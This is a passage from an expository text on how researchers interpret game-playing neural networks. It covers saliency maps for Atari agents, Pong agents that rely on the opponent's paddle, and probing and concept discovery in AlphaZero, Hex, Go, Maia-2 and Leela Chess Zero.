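A different way to study a policy is to change the picture and see whether the output changes. The result is a *saliency map*, a heat map of the parts of the screen that affect the agent's decision. To make one, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred a small region of the frame, ran the frame through the network again and compared the scores it gave to the actions. With π(I) for the scores on the original frame and π(I′) for those on the blurred one, the saliency of the region is

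S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖².

If blurring the ball changes the scores for three actions from (2, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 0), the ball's saliency is 0.5. If blurring a patch of background changes the original scores to (2, 0.9, 0), the patch's saliency is 0.005. Repeating this across the frame gives the saliency map.

The maps seemed to reveal strategies that watching the play alone did not. One Pong agent beat the built-in opponent in over 95% of games, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. As the ball approached, the map lit up around the agent's paddle and hardly at all around the ball. Greydanus and colleagues took this to mean that the agent had learned a fixed routine that exploits how predictable the game is. In Breakout, the network's estimate of future reward became sensitive to the far left of the wall just as the agent began to dig a tunnel there, which lets the ball bounce behind the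 bricks and score quickly.

They also ran a test with a known answer. They added pixels to the frame that encoded an expert player's move, and trained some agents with these hints and others with random values in the same place. Both groups played well and looked alike, but the first group's maps highlighted the hints. So the method can find pixels that matter to an agent. The interpretations of the Pong and Breakout maps go further, because they are also claims about how the agent uses those pixels.

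Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that rested on saliency maps. Only three of the claims came with additional experimental evidence. They then tested some typical claims using versions of the games whose state they could edit. When a researcher moves a brick or an enemy in the game's state, the game draws a normal frame, whereas it would never produce a blurred frame, and the network may respond to one in strange ways.

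If a Breakout agent has learned to aim at tunnels, a tunnel should be salient wherever it is. Atrey and colleagues moved the wall's pattern sideways and also mirrored it, in one case along with the ball and paddle, but the saliency did not follow the tunnel. This counts against the agent having a general concept of a tunnel, though it might still aim at one particular tunnel in its usual place.

Their experiment with Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, casts more doubt on the saliency maps. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. The agent played worse when they replaced the score with random numbers or reset it at intervals, so it did depend on the display, even though the display has no effect on the game. But the display's saliency stayed much the same across changes that harmed the agent to very different degrees. In another test, the saliency of enemies was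 unrelated to how close they were, although people watching had thought the two were linked.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an "exploratory tool", useful for suggesting hypotheses that then need to be tested in separate experiments. That seems right, and the hint pixels are consistent with it. The researchers already knew what those salient pixels contained, so they didn't have to guess what the agent was using them for.

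### The wrong paddle in Pong

Pong later provided a clear example of a map that looked reasonable but did not show what the agent was doing. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents built so that people can inspect them. These agents receive a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels, compute relations such as the distance between two objects, and choose an action with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on those relations.

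In Pong, the tree of one such agent made little use of the ball. It moved the agent's paddle according to the vertical distance between that paddle and the *opponent's*. This works because the game's program makes the opponent follow the ball with a slight delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996. The opponent's paddle may even be the more reliable guide, because the ball flickers on the screen.

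*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) reported that agents playing a custom version of Pong did better against an opponent that always followed the ball than against one that followed it only half the time, perhaps because the opponent's paddle gave them an extra clue to the ball's position.

To find out whether ordinary agents that learn from pixels do this too, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but left it playing. Although the ball was still visible, the agents' scores fell from about 16 points to the level of random play. Saliency maps of such agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested that they played sensibly. When the researchers removed the opponent from the inputs of their inspectable agents and retrained them, those agents learned to play with the opponent either visible or invisible.

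If an agent fails when the opponent's paddle is invisible, that doesn't by itself show that the agent used the paddle to find the ball, because Atari agents can also fail when a game merely looks unfamiliar. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested agents on altered versions of games they had mastered. Turning the paddle and ball red in Breakout cut a PPO agent's score from 391 to 4. Removing the opponent's paddle from the picture might confuse an agent in the same way.

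Another altered game, *lazy enemy*, is a better test. It looks normal, but the opponent stands still while the ball is travelling towards the agent. This should make the game easier, and human players who had practised on the original for 10 to 15 minutes did score higher on the altered version. Most of the agents, which had trained on 200 million frames, scored far lower. The table gives each agent's score, which is its points minus the opponent's and ranges from −21 to 21. DQN is a later version of Mnih and colleagues' method, and IMPALA is another training method, used here with a more complex network.

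| Agent | Normal Pong | Lazy enemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Three further agents also went from winning to losing heavily. Together with the decision tree, this makes it likely that most of these agents rely at least partly on the opponent's paddle to position their own. A more direct test would be to move the opponent's paddle without changing the ball's path and see whether the agent's paddle follows. The shortcut doesn't seem inevitable, since IMPALA's performance dropped little, although it was also the weakest of the three in the normal game.

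The shortcut also makes probe results harder to interpret. If two heights have a correlation of 0.996, a straight line fitted to one predicts the other with an R² of 0.996², or about 0.99. So on frames like those of Delfosse and colleagues, a probe could recover the ball's height almost perfectly from a network that encoded only the opponent's paddle. That R² is higher than the 0.97 and 0.98 that Zhang reports for the ball in the Pong world models. Zhang suggests that the ball is easier to decode in Pong than in Breakout because the scene is simpler. The ball's height could also be easier to decode partly because a probe can infer it from the opponent's paddle, which is much larger than the ball.

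To test whether a probe reads the ball's height or the position of the opponent's paddle, one could fit it on normal frames and test it on frames from the lazy-enemy version, where the ball moves but the opponent's paddle stays still. If the probe's output followed the paddle, the researcher's label "ball height" would not describe what the network encodes. It would still be unclear whether a state that follows the paddle, but serves to meet the ball, represents the paddle or the ball.

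## What do chess, Hex and Go networks encode about the board?

A chess network receives the positions of the pieces but must compute what follows from them, such as whether the king is in check or a bishop can take the queen. Researchers have used probes to look for such features in networks that play chess, Hex and Go. Training made many features much easier to decode from chess networks, whereas the state of the game was harder to decode from the average Atari agent than from an untrained network.

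### The concepts in the AlphaZero study

McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as any function that takes a chess position and returns a number. They wrote 116 concepts themselves, such as whether the side to move is in check, whether it can capture the opponent's queen and whether it has a pawn pinned to its king.

They took the rest from Stockfish 8, whose programmers wrote its evaluation by hand as a total score, the sum of separate scores. The *material* score is based on the value of each side's pieces, and *mobility* on how many squares they attack. *King safety* depends on the pieces attacking the squares around the king and the pawns sheltering it, among other things. *Threats* covers features such as undefended pieces.

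The positions came from 100,000 human games, although AlphaZero had learned only from self-play. For concepts with a range of values, McGrath and colleagues set aside 30,000 further positions for tuning each probe and 30,000 for the final test. The positions stayed the same throughout, so any change in a probe's accuracy had to come from the network.

The probes were *sparse*, which means that most of their weights were zero. Fitting a probe g to the concept values c minimised

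(1/N) Σ (g(zₙ) − cₙ)² + λ Σ |wᵢ|,

where N is the number of positions. The first term is the average squared error. The second adds a cost for every weight that isn't zero, so the probe ends up using only a small part of the layer's 16,384 activations. For concepts with a range of values, the score was R², as in the Atari world models. For yes-or-no concepts it was twice the accuracy minus one, so guessing scores 0 and a probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8.

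McGrath and colleagues repeated this for all twenty layers, and for versions of the network saved during a training run of a million steps. Besides the probes on the raw input, they made two comparisons:

- Probes on the untrained network are necessary because the first layer turns 7,616 input numbers into 16,384 activations, which could make a feature easier to fit without any learning.
- Probes for random numbers show whether the method would find a pattern where there is none. Their score was zero everywhere.

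For many concepts, probes on the raw input and on the untrained network also had low scores.

### When and where the concepts appear

Probes for Stockfish's total score did very badly early in training and began to improve after 16,000 steps. From 64,000 steps onwards, R² after ten layers was above 0.75, and it levelled off at 128,000 steps. Starting at about 32,000 steps, many other concepts, including king safety and mobility, became much easier to read. A second training run, started from different random weights, gave very similar results.

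In the trained network, probe accuracy typically rises over the first layers and stays flat after about the tenth. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers are used to choose the move or to compute features that weren't among the concepts they tested. Those were all human concepts, whereas *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* looks for concepts that humans lack.

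Several concepts follow a different course.

| Concept | Probe accuracy in the trained network |
|---|---|
| In check; can capture the queen | Rises over the first layers |
| Opponent threatens mate in one | Rises throughout the network |
| Stockfish's threats score | Peaks at an early layer, then drops sharply |
| Stockfish's material score | Peaks at an early layer, then drops sharply |
| Difference in simple piece values | Rises with depth |
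| Number of own pawns on the colour of one's only bishop | Low everywhere |

The gradual rise for checks and captures fits the network's convolutional design, in which each layer combines information only from neighbouring squares. A bishop in one corner can attack a queen in the opposite corner, but the network needs several layers to combine information about the two pieces. Probes on the earliest layers can therefore detect only short-range captures.

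McGrath and colleagues found the same progression without labels. They broke each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns and drew these on the board. One pattern in the first layer marked diagonal moves of up to three squares, and later layers extended these moves. Another, in the third layer, seemed to count how many enemy pieces could move to each square. These results make it less likely that the researchers' labels created the concepts. However, people still had to interpret the patterns by eye, and most of those in later layers remain unexplained.

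A mate threat depends on a move the opponent hasn't played, so McGrath and colleagues see the probe for mate threats as evidence that the network looks one move ahead. The probe doesn't test whether the network represents longer sequences of moves.

The drops are harder to interpret, because a later layer may have used the information and discarded it, or may hold it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Either way, someone who probed only the last layer would have concluded that the network ignores Stockfish's threats score.

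The sparsity penalty explains some of the low scores. A linear probe can read each side's simple piece values straight from the input, so in principle it could also read the difference between them. But it would need weights for both sides' pieces all over the board, and the penalty discourages using that many. In the trained network's later layers, a few activations are enough. Many of the low-scoring concepts concern pawns, perhaps because there are more pawns than any other kind of piece and a probe needs more weights to cover them.

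### How can a later layer contain more than the board?

The rising curves may seem impossible, since a network can't add information about a position. The *data processing inequality* makes this puzzle precise. The information that activations z carry about a concept c is

I(c; z) = H(c) − H(c | z),

where H(c) is the uncertainty about c in bits and H(c | z) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows z. Each layer depends on the board only through the layer before it. The inequality says that information about c can then only stay the same or shrink:

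I(c; z⁰) ≥ I(c; z¹) ≥ … ≥ I(c; z²⁰).

Here z⁰ is the input. If the king is in check in half the positions, the uncertainty about check is one bit. The input removes all of it, so no layer can remove more, and a layer that discards information may remove less.

But this measure assumes a decoder that can do any computation, which a linear probe can't. Suppose we want to know whether an enemy bishop is on the same colour of square as our king, as it must be to give check. Let x₁ be 1 if the king is on a dark square and 0 otherwise, and define x₂ the same way for the bishop. Suppose all four combinations are equally common.

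| x₁ (king) | x₂ (bishop) | Same colour? | h = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 1 − x₁ − x₂ + 2h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Together, x₁ and x₂ determine the answer, so they carry the full bit of information, but a linear probe can't extract any of it. Any weight on x₁ helps in half of the cases and hurts just as much in the other half, so the probe does best by always answering 0.5, which gives an R² of 0. If a layer adds h, a weighted sum with negative results set to zero, as in AlphaZero's layers, a linear probe can give the right answer every time, as the last column shows. Its R² rises from 0 to 1, although the information is still exactly one bit.

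In the 2022 journal version of their study, McGrath and colleagues express this with *predictive V-information*, which measures only the information that a given class of probes can use. For linear probes, it is proportional to the R² of the best one. The rising curves therefore show that the network makes information about check or king safety available to linear probes.

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of a layer's activations, and each layer of the network also begins by taking weighted sums of the activations before it. The next layer could therefore directly use any feature that the probe can read, although it may not.

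Whether a feature is linear can also depend on how the researcher describes it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses a network that learned to predict moves in Othello. The first linear probes for the board had high error rates, and a sceptic could have said that the network didn't represent the board. Later linear probes succeeded by classifying each disc as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. A disc's colour depends on both whose it is and whose turn it is, just as the answer in the table depends on both the king and the bishop. AlphaZero's input already describes every position from the side of the player to move, so this difficulty doesn't arise for it.

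### Material, king safety and the value head

A concept can be readable in the middle of a network without affecting its output. To see which concepts go together with AlphaZero's forecast of the result, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict that forecast, v, from the concepts alone:

v̂ = tanh(w · c + b).

Here c is a list of concept values, and the function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, the range of v. The first fit used only the differences between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 training steps, the weights were close to the values that beginners learn, such as three pawns for a knight and five for a rook.

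They then used six of Stockfish's scores. In the 2022 version, the weights for material and space (a measure of safe squares in the centre) first differed clearly from zero after 2,000 steps. The weights for king safety, threats and mobility took more than 8,000 steps to do so. These three scores became important only from about 32,000 steps, when they also became easier to read from the layers.

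Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the study's authors, reached a similar view by comparing games played by versions of AlphaZero from different points in training, before he had seen the other results. In his judgement, the version from 16,000 steps evaluated material only crudely. It lost all 100 games to the version from 32,000 steps, which in turn lost 79 games to the version from 64,000 steps, drew 20 and won one. Kramnik thought the main difference between those two versions was how well they evaluated king safety.

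Probes became able to detect king safety at roughly the same stage of training as it began to predict the network's forecast and appear in its play. This makes it more plausible that the network uses something like king safety. But much else in the network changed at that stage, and McGrath and colleagues stress that their probes measure only correlation.

Among the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off, McGrath and colleagues found 12 where its prediction was much too favourable to White. In all 12, White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange of queens. Stockfish's search plays out such exchanges before applying the evaluation, so the evaluation can ignore a capture that is about to happen. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange and rely on the network's forecast, so that forecast has to account for the capture.

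The network may have been right about the game in these positions even though the probe mispredicted Stockfish's score. A probe's error therefore isn't enough to show that a state of the network is false, because the error may come from a label that doesn't match what the network computes.

### Hex: comparing probes with play

It is difficult to set up a chess position in which only one concept matters. This is easier in Hex, where Lovering and colleagues tested both whether a network encodes a pattern and whether the agent plays it correctly.

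Their agent played on a 9-by-9 board. They chose nine patterns taught in guides to the game. The simplest is the *bridge*, two separated pieces of the same colour that both touch the same two empty cells. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other. Three larger patterns guarantee a connection over longer distances, and another guarantees a connection to the edge. Two concern *ladders*, in which one player pushes along an edge and the other has to block every move. The last two concern cells that aren't worth filling. A *dead* cell can't affect the result whichever player fills it, and a *captured* cell effectively belongs to one player already.

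Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards for each pattern, about 2,000 for fitting the probe and 500 for testing it. To keep the probe from recognising boards without the pattern by some cruder clue, they gave these boards the same numbers of pieces but randomly scattered the pieces that would have formed the pattern. They also made a short-term version of each pattern, which was connected to the player's edges so that using it would win the game at once, and a long-term version without that connection.

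Selectivity, measured against scrambled boards, was high for short-term patterns and slightly lower for long-term ones. The ladder patterns had low selectivity because they lie along the edge and have few possible arrangements, so a probe could recognise them even on scrambled boards. Short-term patterns were easiest to read from the last layers and long-term ones from the middle. Lovering and colleagues suggest that a short-term pattern may need information from the whole board, which takes more layers to combine, or that it may be easier to read near the output because it directly affects the next move.

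The behavioural tests used 100 boards per pattern. For the seven patterns that connect pieces or decide ladders, the agent had to use the pattern on each board or lose. In a bridge test, for instance, the opponent's pieces reach from both edges to the bridge, and the opponent plays into one of its two cells. If the agent doesn't take the other cell, the opponent wins on the next move. By the end of training, the agent could use all seven patterns to win.

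Play began to improve about halfway through training. For most patterns, play improved before the probes did, with improvement defined as the first 5% rise over the starting level. Lovering and colleagues take this as further evidence that the search finds a pattern before the network learns it.

The forced boards may favour this order because the loss in the bridge test is only one move away. A search can find the right reply by trying the alternatives, even if nothing in the network distinguishes a bridge from other arrangements. So a successful move by the whole agent isn't necessarily evidence about a state of its network.

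The network also had to learn the layout of the board because, unlike AlphaZero's chess network, it received the board as one long list that didn't show which cells touch. Lovering and colleagues compared the first layer's weights for each cell and found that neighbouring cells came to have similar weights. By three quarters of the way through training, the cells with the most similar weights were nearly always neighbours. The network seems to have learned the layout at about the same time as it learned patterns, although one might expect the layout to come first.

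### Why the Hex agent fills dead cells

The agent did worse with dead and captured cells, which it should leave alone. Each test started from a board with such a cell, and the agent played against itself to the end of the game. It passed the test if it never filled the cell. At the end of training, it still made this useless move in about a quarter of the tests. Probes for these two patterns also had lower selectivity than most of the others.

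The agent may waste moves when it is winning easily even if it understands dead cells, because its reward is the same for a quick win and a slow one. In one position from its own games, six moves would have brought the win closer, and almost all possible moves had a value above 0.98. The agent took longer than necessary in 49 of 100 attempts to finish that game.

Under success semantics, a false belief that a dead cell is worth filling should lead to failure, but filling the cell changes nothing in a game that is already decided. Testing whether the agent treats the cell as useless would need a close position, where the agent needs every move.

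Lovering and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't check whether the network's mistakes in recognising a pattern lead to mistakes in play on the same board. They add that because the opponent was about to win in every forced test, an agent might pass all of them by blocking the opponent's chain, without having a separate state for each pattern.

### What Go players write about

Some ideas that Go players use, such as *sente* (roughly, having the initiative), are hard to turn into a formula. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, used comments by human players instead of formulas. They collected 10,000 games that volunteers had annotated for weaker players on the Go Teaching Ladder website. The 9,524 games on full-size boards had 458,182 comments, half of them no longer than 14 words.

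They labelled each position in two ways. Simple rules checked for four patterns on the board:

- *walls*, or rows of four or more stones
- *eyes*, empty points that stones of one colour surround completely
- *cuts*, moves that keep two enemy groups apart
- moves that start or continue a *ladder*, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board.

A second set of labels recorded which of 30 common Go terms appeared in the comment. Probes for 60 other words, such as "the" and "looking", served as a control.

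One of the two networks had learned to imitate the moves in 228,000 games. The other, ELF OpenGo, had learned by reinforcement, much as AlphaZero did. The probes were scored by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). An AUC of 0.91 for "pincer" means that if we pick at random one position whose comment mentions a pincer and one whose comment doesn't, the probe gives the first a higher score 91% of the time. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

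| Label | Imitation | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Four board patterns (average) | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Go terms in comments (average) | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Pincer (an attack on a stone near a corner) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ko (a repeating capture) | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari (a threat to capture) | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Sente (the initiative) | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Up (towards the centre) | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Board patterns were easiest to read from early layers, and Go terms from later ones. Tomlin and colleagues take this as a sign that the later layers encode something like the abstract ideas in the comments. The probes predicted Go terms better than they predicted the control words, and they worked better on the imitation network than on an untrained copy.

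A probe for a word predicts what a commentator will mention, which can differ from what is on the board. Commentators often leave out an obvious threat or discuss a move that nobody played. This helps explain the low scores for "atari", but it also makes the high scores harder to interpret. The control word "opponents" had an AUC of 0.85 in one network and 0.89 in the other, higher than nearly all the Go terms, probably because it tends to appear in comments about particular kinds of position.

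The two networks' scores were very similar, with a correlation of 0.97. ELF OpenGo scored slightly higher, which may be because its input includes part of the game's history or because it is a stronger player. So the study gives little reason to think that learning from reward in particular produces these states.

Ladders had the lowest scores of the four patterns, even though the probe only had to find moves that start or continue one. Predicting who will win a ladder is harder, because a single stone on the far side of the board can decide it. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) froze two Go networks and trained a new output on each to predict whether the chased stones would escape. Half of the ladders in their data ended in escape, so always giving the same answer would be right 50% of the time.

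The new output was right in 59.15% of cases with a purely convolutional network and in 80.01% with a network that also had transformer blocks, which can combine information from distant points in one step. Ju and colleagues counted undecided answers as wrong, so some of the convolutional network's failures may have been weak signals rather than wrong ones. Both networks had learned from a million human games, so the difference reflects their design rather than self-play.

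### Newer probes of chess networks

Recent studies of chess have mostly examined networks that learned from recorded games or from another program's judgements. These studies help explain how a feature's readability relates to good play, though they don't show what an agent learns from reward.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, probed a network that plays at grandmaster level without search. They tested for six strategic ideas, such as control of the centre and knights on strong outposts. Probe accuracy reached about 85% in the early layers and fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15 of 18. Probes fitted on ordinary chess did worse on Chess960, in which the back-row pieces start in random order. Accuracy for knight outposts, for example, fell from 83.6% to 72.4%.

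Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and that its deeper layers become "alien", but neither conclusion seems secure. The threats score also becomes harder to read from AlphaZero's later layers, and a network doesn't have to keep a feature in the same form after using it. The Chess960 set had only 40 positions for each idea, which may be why probes fitted on that set alone did worse still. The network also plays far worse at Chess960, so it may simply encode those positions less well.

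*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) obtains move probabilities from each layer of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. It then calculates how much these moves would change the value of a Stockfish concept, such as king safety, on average. If a layer gives a probability of 0.8 to a move that raises king safety by 0.5, and 0.2 to one that lowers it by 0.5, the average change is 0.3. This measure would reveal cases where a probe finds king safety in a layer whose preferred moves do nothing to improve it.

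Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, found a large gap of this kind. They studied Maia-2, a network that predicts human players' moves, including their mistakes. Its input contains the players' ratings, so the same network can imitate a beginner or an expert. They selected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating but finds the best move at higher ones. They fitted probes for 172 concepts, mostly about threats, king safety and control of squares.

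The probes were right about 96% of the time, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating of the player Maia-2 was imitating. When that rating was below 1200, Maia-2 chose the best move in only 14.4% of the test positions. Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the last layer, which turns the network's final 1,024 activations into moves. With the retrained layer, the network chose the best move 82.8% of the time at the same low rating.

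The retrained layer's success shows that the activations contained enough information to choose the right moves, but not that the original network was close to playing them, because that layer had been trained on similar positions with the right answers. If a probe detects a threat equally well before a blunder and before the best move, we can't use it to predict which of the two the network will play.

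## Do probes find the agent's concepts or only ours?

A probe can find only concepts that a researcher has already defined. McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function that someone writes down before the probing starts. If AlphaZero's network sorted positions in a way that no chess book describes, their probes would have missed it because no label would have matched it. A successful probe shows that the activations contain enough information to work out the researcher's label, but the network may still divide up positions differently.

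### Two definitions of an unsafe king

Suppose a network has one activation for the number of enemy pieces attacking the squares around the king (a), and another for the number of pawns missing from the king's shelter (s). Nothing in the network combines the two. One researcher thinks attackers matter more and calls a king unsafe if 2a + s is at least 4. Another gives more weight to missing pawns and calls it unsafe if a + 3s is at least 4.

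| Position | a | s | 2a + s | Unsafe? | a + 3s | Unsafe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 4 | yes | 2 | no |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 | no | 6 | yes |
| C | 2 | 2 | 6 | yes | 8 | yes |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | 0 | no |

A linear probe can learn either definition perfectly, since it only needs the right two weights. The definitions give different results for A and B, and the network contains neither definition, because the probe does the adding. A control task with random labels wouldn't reveal the problem, because the probe would fail on the random labels and still succeed on both definitions.

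In real games, attackers and missing pawns probably tend to occur together, so most positions would look like C or D, where the two definitions agree. A probe for "unsafe king" would therefore score well even on a network that encoded only the attackers. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Testing on held-out positions doesn't rule it out, because the two features occur together there too.

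The rules of chess often prevent the obvious remedy, which is to change one feature and hold the others fixed. If a queen is pinned to its king, for example, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Some labels also include a judgement. Stockfish's threats score depends on which threats exist and on how much its programmers thought each one was worth. If a probe predicts this score poorly, the network may not represent the threats, or it may represent them but weight them differently.

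### Taking activations apart without labels

Another approach is to look for structure in the activations first and name it afterwards. McGrath and colleagues did this with *non-negative matrix factorisation*. Each layer of AlphaZero's network has 256 activations for each of the 64 squares. The method approximates the list z of 256 numbers for a square as a weighted sum of 36 fixed lists, called factors:

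z ≈ ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + … + ω₃₆f₃₆.

The factors f are the same for every square and position, while the weights ω vary. None of these numbers may be negative. For example, if the only factors were (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 2), the activations (4, 1, 4) would be twice the first factor plus the second. For each layer, the researchers used 10,000 positions to find the factors that gave the smallest squared error.

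They then shaded each square of a board by the weight of one factor and looked for a pattern. This is how they found the factors for diagonal moves and for the enemy pieces that can reach a square. Another factor seemed to mark good moves for the player, including the capture of an undefended queen.

The factorisation used no chess labels, so these patterns are stronger evidence than probe results that the network itself works with something like moves and captures. Still, the researchers chose the number of factors and assumed that activations aligned with a square are about that square. Many factors in later layers remain unexplained. McGrath and colleagues suggest that 36 may be the wrong number of factors, that the information may no longer line up with the squares, or that the factors may be too complex to understand without the earlier layers.

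They also followed single activations through the network and measured which pieces each one correlated with. One activation aligned with the square e4 correlated with a pair of opposing central pawns in all twenty layers. Another correlated with an enemy bishop in the centre in the first layer, later with an enemy pawn on e4, and finally with a knight on c3 attacking e4, so a label that fit it in the first layer would be wrong by the end.

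### Searching for concepts that humans lack

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for concepts that human chess players lack. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can teach another to help with a task. They represent each concept in the network as a list of weights v, one for each activation in a layer. The 2025 journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, describes the search in detail.

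1. **Find positions that took AlphaZero a long time to learn.** The researchers took two versions of AlphaZero 75 Elo points apart, a gap at which the stronger player should score about 61%. They kept positions from AlphaZero's games in which the two networks preferred different moves.
2. **Compare plans.** In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it chooses and others that it rejects. The researchers looked for the v with the smallest total weight for which v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the chosen line and a rejected one. If the chosen plan avoids something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.
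3. **Teach the concept to another network.** They collected further positions in which v separates the chosen line from a rejected one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of them. It learned to copy the final version's move probabilities on some of these positions, and the researchers tested it on the rest. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.
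4. **Check that the concept is new.** They tried to rebuild v from the main directions in which activations vary across human games, and then from the same number of directions for AlphaZero's games. They kept v only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error however many they used. This eliminated 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would survive the third step and 17 or 18 the fourth.

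As a small example of the second step, suppose a layer has two activations. Their values are (3, 1) and then (4, 1) along the chosen line, and (1, 1) and then (2, 3) along the rejected one. A v of zeros would satisfy the inequality as written, so we require a margin of 1. The smallest solution is then v = (0.5, 0), which scores the chosen line 1.5 and then 2, and the rejected line 0.5 and then 1. Only the first activation has a nonzero weight, so the concept is whatever that activation responds to.

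To decide which layers to search, Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counted the independent directions in which the activations varied. In layer 19 they found 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters' games, although the inputs from AlphaZero's games varied slightly less. They searched this layer and a layer of the policy head, where they found a similar difference.

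After 50 passes through a small set of positions, the student networks played the test positions as well as AlphaZero did after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. But the students trained on a concept also improved more on random positions, so their training may have taught them something broader than a single concept.

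The novelty test is also limited because it compares games rather than what players know. Grandmasters might understand an idea but rarely get a position in which to use it, or avoid it because it is too risky against a human opponent. The researchers also used AlphaZero's network to describe the human games. A concept passes the test if AlphaZero's games express it better than human games do, so some human players may still know it.

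### What four grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player worked on three or four concepts in three stages, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. The players first solved puzzles without help, then saw the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero had calculated, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

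| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The journal version gives a standard error of 0.12, but eight gains, three ties and two losses imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the average is less certain than reported. Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept because it had so few players. They also note that the puzzles varied in difficulty and that the players may have overthought some of them.

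The players may also have simply learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with champions, who look for such moves all the time. A control group that studied AlphaZero's lines in unrelated positions before taking the same final test could have tested this explanation. Schut and colleagues made a comparison of this kind for the student networks but not for the grandmasters.

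It is also hard to say what the players learned. One player's score rose from zero to two out of four on a concept that two of the published puzzles illustrate. In the first puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to move a bishop straight to e3. AlphaZero first puts it on g5, where a pawn can attack it, and then retreats it to e3. This draws the pawn to h6, which weakens Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. In the second, White makes a quiet queen move and later sacrifices a pawn near its own king to open the position.

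Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical opportunities to serve long-term and preventive aims, but they concede that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. They also found links between the concept and the human concepts of space and recapturing pieces. Any description has to use existing words, so it will make a new concept sound like a mixture of old ones.

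If the grandmasters did learn this concept, then a person and a network can share a concept that has no name in chess books and that the researchers can't name either. Alternatively, v may only separate good lines from worse ones in a mixed set of positions, and the grandmasters may have improved for some other reason.

### Names for Leela's features

Newer methods look for far more features at once. Linear probes need labelled examples, as *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) points out, but *sparse autoencoders* don't. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild activations x from a large dictionary of features. Its training minimises

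‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|,

where x̂ is the rebuilt version and fᵢ is how strongly feature i is active. The second term, like the penalty in the sparse probes, keeps most features inactive for any one input.

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) applies the method to networks trained on chess and Othello. It uses a layer where linear probes had already recovered many properties of the board.

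In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) used related methods on Leela Chess Zero. They broke down the computation in each layer into features and guessed a rule for each feature from the squares where it was most active. They then tested some of the rules for precision (how often the rule holds when the feature is active) and recall (how often the feature is active when the rule holds).

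| Proposed rule: the feature marks | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy knight | 100% | 100% |
| An enemy piece that one's own pawn can take | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| An exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| A threat of mate by the enemy queen | 67.0% | 10.0% |
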